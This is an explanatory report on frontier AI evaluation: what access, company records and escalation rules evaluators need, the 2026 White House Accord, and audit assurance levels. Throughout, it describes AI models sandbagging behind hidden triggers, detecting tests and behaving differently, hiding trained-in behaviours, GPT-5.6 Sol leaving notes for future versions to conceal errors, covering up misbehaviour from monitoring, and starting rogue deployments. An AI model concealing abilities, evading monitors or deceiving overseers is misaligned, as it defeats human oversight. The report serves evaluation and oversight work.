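# Access, Reproducibility and Escalation Rules for Frontier AI Evaluation

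## Who evaluates frontier AI, and what do the rules leave open?

Frontier AI evaluation tests today's most capable general-purpose AI models, and the companies that build them, for signs of serious danger. The developer, the company that trains a model, does much of this work itself. Outside evaluators do the rest, either independently or for an evaluation body, an institution that sets the terms of evaluations, carries them out, or both. Any such body has to decide what its evaluators may see and test, what makes a result checkable by others, and what happens when a result is alarming. As of late 2026, evaluators and developers have no agreed standards for these decisions, although companies and governments increasingly cite outside evaluation as a reason to trust the models.

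### One test, from design to release

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes an evaluation, at its simplest, as a series of questions or scenarios that researchers put to a model, followed by an analysis of its responses. Suppose, for example, that a developer is close to releasing a model and wants to know whether it could help an unskilled attacker break into computer networks.

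Large developers have written policies on severe risks, usually called frontier AI frameworks, that set thresholds for the levels of ability that count as dangerous. Testers then need tasks that show whether a model has reached a threshold. A common choice is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model tries to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the developers' industry body, advises reviewers to ask whether such exercises measure real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. It also cautions against tests that are too easy to give a warning and tests so difficult that they miss a risk the model already poses.

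Next, the testers need a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model that the developer saved during training. Later training can add or suppress abilities, so a result for one checkpoint may not hold for the version released to the public. The testers run the checkpoint inside a harness, the software that provides the model's tools, memory and prompts and sets limits such as the number of attempts it may make.

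A first run rarely shows the most that a model can do, so testers spend time on elicitation, which means bringing out its full ability through better prompting, better tools or further training. If they do too little of this, the model may fail at tasks that a patient attacker could get it to complete, and the test produces a false negative, reporting no danger where there is one. Where they have access, testers also read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text it writes before its answer. This can help them tell whether the model failed because it lacked the skill or because a tool was broken, or reveal that the model was treating the task as a possible test.

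If the model crosses the threshold, the developer can add safeguards instead of cancelling the release. These are measures, such as trained refusals and filters, that stop the model from giving harmful help. The developer can then have testers try to get round them. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a matter of judgement, and depends partly on who will be able to use the model. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described the process to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before the decision on release.

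### What a test can be a test of

The break-in exercise measured a capability, while the attempt to get round the filters tested safeguards. The two results can differ, because a model may be skilled at hacking but reliably refuse to do it.

Tests of behaviour examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm, including whether it lies or takes on work that nobody assigned. These questions became more pressing in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Tests of company practice need not involve running a model. The evaluator examines the developer's safety protocols and checks whether staff followed them and whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. In the invented case, an evaluator of company practice might accept every score and still object that ten easy exercises could not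 justify the release.

It is uncertain how far any of these results apply outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, thinks the problem is getting worse because each step from a bare model to a full system, and then to several agents working together, adds new sources of variation. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where they believe no one is watching.

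That is a serious worry, since it affects the behaviour that evaluators most want to see, but it does not make the tests worthless. Mallen believes there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to serve some very long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the nonprofit Transluce, counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models.

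### The evaluators

Developers' own teams know their models best and can test them throughout training, but they work for the company that wants to release the product. The Frontier Model Forum sees outside evaluators as a complement to these teams, not a replacement, and describes three uses for them: confirming the developer's own tests, trying different methods on the same question, and supplying expertise or extra staff. The third use helps the developer but doesn't necessarily give the public an independent check, so readers learn little when a company says only that it "worked with a third party."

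The independent organisations include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit best known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research looks for deception and for models that covertly pursue their own goals. Transluce studies the behaviour of AI systems and builds tools for examining them. Stosz also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology.

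Commercial firms are newer to this work. In September 2026, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and has access to its internal systems and staff. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in either company's press releases.

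Nonprofits also have ties to AI companies. METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Some ties are hard to avoid because the field is so small. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, points out that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. A rule that barred anyone with a past connection might leave nobody to do the tests.

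Governments have their own evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier models. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. Unlike these bodies, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers under the AI Act.

These governments also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network completed its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July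 2026. The document is for third-party evaluators and covers the choice of objectives and benchmarks, comparability between evaluations, elicitation, and the running and logging of tests. It does not cover how much access evaluators should demand or whom they should contact about an alarming result.

### The White House Accord

The most prominent recent commitment to outside evaluation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new official term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the six as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed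 his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that others, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

The signatories committed to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what people intend), with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team is to check that these controls work. The company is also to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". An independent board committee is to receive everyone's reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

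In the accord text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor's task is to assess whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Read literally, this covers only safeguards and company practice. An auditor could arguably complete the task by examining the developer's monitoring, without independently testing what the model can do.

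It is also unclear who may carry out the assessments. In the opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objected that the accord does not define a qualified assessor or independence, and has no rule for conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. She also noted that "auditor" and "evaluator" suggest different skills: technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and internal controls. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in formal qualifications.

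News reports support her account of the gaps, though. Reuters reported in October that the signatories had not settled how the reviews should work. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) found no penalties in the text and nothing on who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that there was no single testing methodology.

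No one has the job of enforcing the agreement, either. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a stopgap for federal legislation that the president continues to oppose. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law and agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

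CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the timetable that the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their controls, and their board committees will aim to meet by the same day. The auditor may therefore be hired a month before there are standards for the controls it will audit. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), the signatories stressed the need for auditing standards and will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. If the Forum writes those standards, the industry will have set the terms of its own audit.

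### Access, reproducibility and escalation

The missing rules fall into three kinds. Access rules cover what evaluators may see and test, under what conditions and for how long. Time alone can determine how much a test is worth. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release and reduced the scope of its work, but received only four. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, attributes the short timelines to the companies having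 all the bargaining power, and says only a legal mandate would change that. A lack of time would also have affected the invented break-in test, most likely by cutting short the elicitation.

Reproducibility rules concern whether someone else could check the result. To repeat the break-in test, a second team would need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rubric. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that these are often difficult to get, and that the lack of technical standards makes results from different assessors hard to compare. The reports that developers publish with new models, usually called system cards, often contain little detail about how the testers reached their results, so outsiders often can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.

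Escalation rules set out who must hear of an alarming result, who must act, and by when, before anyone has a reason to argue about those steps. Desai gives the example of an evaluator who finds a serious cybersecurity vulnerability in a frontier model, and a developer who disputes the finding or presses for a narrower scope. Under the accord, the evaluator's report goes to the board committee, which is to ensure that the company remedies the problem. The commitment includes no deadline for doing so, and no recipient outside the company if the board sides with management.

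Weakness in one set of rules makes the others less effective. A developer can more easily dismiss an alarming result that nobody can repeat, and an evaluator with four days and partial access to the model may not find an alarming result to report.

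## How much access to the model does an evaluator need?

An evaluator could run the invented break-in test through an ordinary chat window. But if the model failed, the evaluator would struggle to tell whether it lacked the skill, refused, or recognised the test and held back. Deeper access helps to rule out these explanations, so how much an evaluator needs depends on the question and on how much harm a false negative could do.

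Researchers usually sort access into three classes. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals or special versions of it, and white-box access gives full access to the weights and internal computations. The boundaries vary between papers. One example is the "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts it as black-box access, because the evaluator still sees only inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists it as "outside-the-box" access, together with training data and source code. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), "grey-box" means logs and prompts without any internals. A contract that promises "grey-box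 access" is therefore very vague unless it also lists what the evaluator will get.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, called for white-box and outside-the-box access so that evaluators could mount stronger attacks and diagnose what they found. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that black-box access is the necessary minimum, partly because its results reflect how the system would behave in practice. The two positions are compatible, since a necessary minimum can still be too little for some questions.

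### What each form of access adds

With ordinary queries, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. This shows what the product will do when someone asks it for harmful help, and doing it before release means that an obvious danger does not go unnoticed until the public has the model. It is a poor way to find the limit of the model's abilities, because the safeguards get in the way and caps on the number of queries may leave too few runs to support a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that some providers switch to weaker versions of a model when their servers are overloaded, without telling the evaluator. Even ordinary queries aren't guaranteed. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days. They could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026),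 in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

Without the raw chain of thought, an evaluator can mistake a refusal for inability, or good behaviour in a suspected test for good behaviour in general. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company, and found no sabotage. They had the full chain of thought for Anthropic's three models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5, so they were less likely to notice if GPT-5 suspected a test. This matters because such suspicions were common. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined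 to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model voiced such suspicions so often.

Output probabilities show answers that the model could have given but didn't. A model produces text one piece at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece before one is picked. An ordinary query reveals only the pick. If a model gives the correct option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 5%, an evaluator who asks the question several times may never see that option, but the probabilities reveal it at once. Access to these probabilities therefore reduces the false negatives that come from too few samples. It is less useful in a long break-in exercise, where success depends on a chain of choices.

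Testing a version with safeguards removed shows what the model could do for someone who got past its protections. The developer can switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers, supply a helpful-only model, or do both. The evaluator is then much less likely to mistake a refusal for a lack of skill. Comparing the protected and unprotected versions also shows how much of the model's apparent safety comes from the safeguards.

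Fine-tuning goes further, since the evaluator trains the model on examples they choose. It tests whether an ability is absent or only suppressed by earlier training. This is especially relevant if customers will be able to fine-tune the model, or if the weights might leak.

An evaluator with access to several checkpoints can see when an ability appeared and whether later training hid it, and is less likely to judge a model safe on the basis of one weak checkpoint. Souly and colleagues used an earlier checkpoint of Opus 4.5, along with Sonnet 4.5, to find research topics likely to provoke unusual behaviour, then built their tests of the later version around those topics. The later version was unavailable for one comparison, so they used the released model, which had behaved very similarly on their other measures of test awareness.

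The deepest level, white-box access, covers the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes while it processes an input. It also covers gradients, which show how small changes to the model or its input would alter the output. With activations, evaluators can train a probe, a small classifier that detects internal signs of behaviour such as lying. They can also change the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic. Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness, unsafe behaviour increased, reaching 8% in one trial. Evaluators limited to ordinary queries would probably have missed this.

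### Abilities that prompting missed

The clearest evidence for fine-tuning access comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025). They applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The subject was biology that people could misuse. They saved eight copies of the model during training with each method and added one public model, for a total of 65 models to test. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five attacks that worked through prompts and six that tampered with the activations or weights.

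The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of this biology. One of the most successful unlearning methods lowered its score to 26%, about what guessing would produce. The best prompt attack raised the score to only 28%, so an evaluator limited to prompts could reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack brought the score back to 66%.

In 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The researchers also tried a private attack from AISI that most of them had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it in 60 models. The fine-tuning was modest, with no attack using more than 16 training steps or 128 examples. All 65 models were derived from the same small model, so much larger models may behave differently.

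Sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do during a test, is a harder case than unlearning, which hides an ability by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* to see whether evaluators would notice it. One team prepared five models and trained two to underperform unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were harmless, but two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages while reasoning.

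The second team had to find the underperformers. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and declared only Cedar, one of the two underperformers, fit for deployment.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It trained a model on one correct solution to a test question, then checked whether the model's score on the whole test jumped. Cedar's did, and the team's confidence that Cedar was underperforming rose from 25% to 96%. Overall, the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. The other underperformer, Oak, was holding back on a hacking exercise, but the team ran out of time to try the method there and dropped its earlier, correct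 suspicion of Oak. Later analysis found that one training example would have raised Oak's score on that exercise by about 35 percentage points.

Training also raised the scores of some harmless models, by 10 points in one case, which kept the team suspicious of a model that was not concealing any ability. This is a serious problem for proving concealment, but a smaller one for an evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do, because the higher score is informative whatever caused the lower one.

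The contest did not cleanly compare black-box and white-box testing, because the first phase already included probes. The probes had pointed to Cedar, but the team did not trust them enough to act on the result. The researchers also caution that a model trained to respond to a trigger may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms without having been trained to.

### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues tried to turn these possibilities into terms that evaluators and developers could negotiate. Their taxonomy has three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. Model access ranges from no access before release, through black-box and grey-box access, to white-box access.

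The second dimension covers four kinds of information: the training data, the way the developer will deploy the model, the developer's own evaluations, and its safety measures. For each kind, disclosure can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. Minimal disclosure about internal evaluations might be a simple statement that they do not conflict with the outside evaluator's findings, which METR once received from OpenAI. Comprehensive disclosure would include full reports and transcripts. (Company records and staff interviews more generally raise further questions.)

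The third dimension is time, which ranges from no access before release to more than 20 business days. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have little chance to design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. A longer period takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The model may also change so much during that period that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

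From these dimensions the authors built three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes the access from the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; raw chain of thought; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; filters on or off | Fine-tuning without restrictions on the data; control over how the model picks its output; output probabilities; the filters' responses | Full activations, gradients and raw output scores; fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator defines; full access to the filters |
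| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; included topics open to misuse; the document setting out intended behaviour; areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents of the datasets; how the developer selected and processed them; safety protections |
| Deployment | The developer's standing instructions to the model; its tools and permissions | Details of connections to tools, data and applications; settings used when the model runs | Design of the software around the model, including how it filters outside information |
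| Internal evaluations | Statements about results, including conflicting ones, dangerous tendencies and elicitation | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well safeguards work |
| Safety measures | List of measures; performance figures; design of filters, monitors and refusals | Nothing further | Thresholds at which filters act; safety training data; internal rules on staff access |
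| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, and AL2 for releases with a significant jump in ability. AL3 might suit cases where the jump is larger still, the decision to release depends on the evaluation, or technical tools can protect the developer's secrets. They believe the levels correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

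Even AL1 requires more access than some evaluators have received. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and SecureBio had four days with Astra. All of these evaluations would have failed AL1's time requirement.

The authors nevertheless think that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier developers. They consider it unlikely to create significant security risks, and expect existing measures to address any that remain, such as non-disclosure agreements and fine-tuning interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers. Developers have provided many of the components before. Some have let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data or see output probabilities, while OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters and details of known weaknesses. These precedents come from different arrangements, so they are better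 evidence that the components are feasible than that any evaluator has had all of them at once.

White-box access has much less of a track record. The paper reports no known case, as of January 2026, of an outside evaluator trying it on a closed frontier model, although it relied on public information and could have missed private arrangements. AL2 excludes activations but includes fine-tuning, which produced the most useful results in both of the experiments above. Those experiments therefore support the case for AL2 more directly than the case for AL3.

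### How many attempts are enough?

Evaluators need enough time to run many attempts, because a short test can miss a dangerous capability. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that ten all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An evaluator who stopped there would more likely than not report that the model could not do the task. With sixty attempts, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 5%.

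If each attempt takes eight hours and the developer allows four to run at once, ten attempts take three rounds, or one day. Sixty attempts take fifteen rounds, or five days of continuous running for a single task, assuming nothing breaks. An evaluator with a four-day window could not finish. If the model succeeded only 1% of the time, there would be about a 55% chance that all sixty attempts failed. Reducing that chance to 5% would take roughly 300 attempts, which a patient attacker may well have time to make.

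The calculation assumes that the attempts fail independently. If a badly written prompt or a broken tool makes every attempt fail, running sixty of them only repeats the mistake. The evaluator needs time to read the transcripts, find the fault and start again, and this is a large part of what 20 business days would make possible.

Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. If fine-tuning raised the success rate from 5% to 50%, the chance of ten attempts all failing would be only about one in a thousand. The evaluator would then be measuring what the model could do after further training rather than what it does now. Charnock and colleagues accept such trade-offs only up to a point, because they think some weaknesses, such as a hidden trigger planted during training, would remain very hard to find through prompts even with all the documentation.

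### Does deeper access change the verdict?

A developer could reply that most of this makes little difference in practice, and some recent experiments support that view. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models not to confess, then had an AI agent investigate each one with different tools.

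With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to between 52% and 58%. Tools that read or changed the activations were less effective. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but on the models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

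These results are a good reason to doubt that white-box access is always better. They are a weaker argument for limiting evaluators to chat access, because the best tools used more than that. For example, these tools let the agent write the start of the model's answer or have the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format. *AuditBench* also tested for hidden behaviours, not hidden abilities, and none of its tools involved fine-tuning.

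Goyal and colleagues found that the value of access depends heavily on the task. They trained probes with different amounts of access, data and computing power. When the task was to measure how differently a simple model treated two groups of people, access to its internals added little because its outputs already contained the necessary information. When the task was to tell whether a developer had swapped in the model's response to a different input, probes did no better than guessing until they had access to more than the prediction, regardless of how much data or computing power they used. This result is concerning for evaluators who cannot assume the developer is honest, even though it comes from small, artificial models.

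Their third task was to detect lies by four open language models. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfectly separating lies from honest replies. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the internals, the average score was 0.90. With 100 transcripts and the activations from a single layer near the output, it was 0.92, and with both that layer and the 3,000 transcripts, it was 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. A developer could have given evaluators most of the benefit without giving them access to the whole model.

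That benefit was less reliable when the researchers tested the probes on kinds of lies absent from the training data. The average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lies, more access made the score worse. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also describes probes as varying from model to model and struggling with unfamiliar types of deception. An evaluation body looking for a previously unseen form of deception should not expect activations to show conclusively whether it is present.

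Another objection to tampering is that ordinary users of a closed model cannot change its weights or activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* partly supports this objection, because getting a behaviour by altering the internals does not show that any prompt would produce it. An evaluator should therefore report a fine-tuned score as an estimate of the model's maximum capability, not a prediction of what users will get. But if the developer's case for release is that the model lacks a dangerous ability, the evaluator needs to test that maximum.

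The objection to deeper access is therefore strongest for routine updates, questions that evaluators can answer from outputs, and the deepest white-box methods, and much weaker for dangerous capabilities. Deeper access may well leave most verdicts unchanged, but nobody can tell in advance which ones it will change, and in the sandbagging contest the evaluators were ready to deploy one of the two models with hidden abilities. Until probes detect unfamiliar kinds of deception more reliably, an evaluation body has a stronger case for demanding fine-tuning access than access to activations.

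## Which company records and staff should evaluators be able to reach?

Evaluators need the developer's records and the help of its staff to check some of its most important claims, even if they have full access to the model's weights. They cannot tell from the weights how the developer trained the model, what the model did last month on the developer's own computers, or whether someone skipped a step in the safety policy before a release.

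### What a model test cannot show

Under an agreement with OpenAI that the two announced in November 2026, Apollo Research will look for subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. According to the announcements, which the AI blogger Zvi quotes at length, Apollo will assess four claims: training did not encourage subversion, demanding tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. An outsider with good access to the model could investigate the claim about demanding tests and part of the claim about detectable reasoning. The claims about training and internal use concern past events, and most of the evidence for them is in the company's files.

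Developers now do much of their training through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards attempts that look successful. If the scoring system cannot tell real solutions from fake ones, the model may learn to fake solutions. Training can also produce stranger behavior. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and rule-breaking from users.

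A test of the finished model could easily miss a habit like that, and Redwood Research considers current tests for covert abilities weak. With the training records, an evaluator can look for the cause instead. The most useful records are the training data, transcripts of the model's attempts and reasoning, the reward each attempt earned, and notes on what the developer changed when it noticed a problem. If attempts that hid a mistake earned high rewards, the claim that training did not encourage concealment is doubtful, even if the finished model behaves well.

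Developers use their best models inside the company before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a model can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it. An internal model may be able to edit the company's code or start jobs on its computers, so the danger depends on its permissions and supervision as well as its abilities. To investigate, evaluators need transcripts of the model's work, alerts from the monitoring systems, records of how staff responded, and the files on past incidents. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's approach to investigating incidents also includes interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. This could show whether an incident was an isolated failure or part of a wider problem.

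A lack of alerts is weak evidence of good behaviour unless evaluators know how much misbehaviour the monitoring would have caught. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect their observability tools like any critical security system. In tests from the inside, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, and a METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

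A company's claim that it follows its own policy is the hardest to check by testing its models. Suppose the developer in the invented break-in case has promised that its security team will approve new filters before any release. The filters would get the same test score whether the team approved them, objected to them or never saw them. To check this, an evaluator would need the dated approvals, the minutes of the release meeting and earlier drafts of the risk assessment.

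Even these may omit an objection that someone raised in conversation, so evaluators also need to talk to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said of such interviews, "They help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The interviews should be private, because an engineer is unlikely to criticise a release in front of the manager who approved it. Evaluators also need a say in whom they interview. If the company chooses everyone, evaluators may get a misleading picture even when each person answers honestly.

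Some reviews have already used this kind of evidence. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic again shared non-public material for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR decided that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which is not the same as finding that the risk was high. Further runs of the model would probably not have exposed this weakness in Anthropic's reasoning.

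### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit that reports "no serious problems" deserves much more trust if the auditors checked the company's claims than if they took its word for them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the founding framework of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes a scale for expressing this difference. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI.

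The paper proposes that auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors might need to see the model's internals, the training process, how computing power is allocated and records of the company's decisions, and to interview staff. Audits meant to provide more assurance require more of this access.

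The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, which are separate from the AL1 to AL3 scale for model access:

- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit that mainly concerns a particular system. The auditors depend heavily on information from the company, so their conclusion is only as good as that information. The paper describes this as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
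- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of risks across the company. It supports some confidence in how the developer operates as well as in the system under test. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction. Auditors take fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, so their conclusions depend less on its candour.
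- **AAL-4** involves continuous verification that would hold up against a dishonest company. Auditors at this level could rule out any deception large enough to change their conclusions.

To check a company's claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use, an AAL-1 auditor might read the company's summary of its alerts. An AAL-2 auditor might read the alerts themselves and interview the staff who handled them. An AAL-4 auditor would also need a way to establish that nobody had deleted or altered any alerts. According to the paper, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so for now every audit of a frontier developer has to assume some honesty on the company's part.

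Many of the paper's contributors work for AI evaluation organisations, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, that would gain from greater demand for audits. The proposal would also burden these organisations, for example by requiring them to disclose financial relationships and by imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers. The paper acknowledges that audits have real costs, which rise with the level of assurance.

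They also point out that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it and its users' behaviour change. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw it when those conditions no longer apply. An evaluator who visits once before each release would find this difficult, which is one of the better arguments for placing evaluators inside the company.

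### From test accounts to desks inside the company

Outside evaluators began with much less access. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked readers not to think of its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits, partly because it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. As late as November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* defined third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims. That definition gives outside evaluators little reason to examine the company itself.

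An ordinary pre-release evaluation still looks much like this. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided remote access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, along with the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up the harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire. Apart from the questionnaire answers, all of this was access to the model or help with running it.

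For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (which harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them).

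METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. Tests of the models alone could not have supported this conclusion, because the agents' opportunities depended on each company's security and monitoring. The assessment was not tied to a product release, so it could cover models that companies were using only internally.

Its weakness was that the companies could leave without public notice. METR acknowledged that any of them could have withdrawn partway through for any reason, and a company with embarrassing records would have had the strongest reason to do so. Four companies completed the process, but readers can't tell whether a fifth dropped out. METR also wrote that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced the design, including this exit option.

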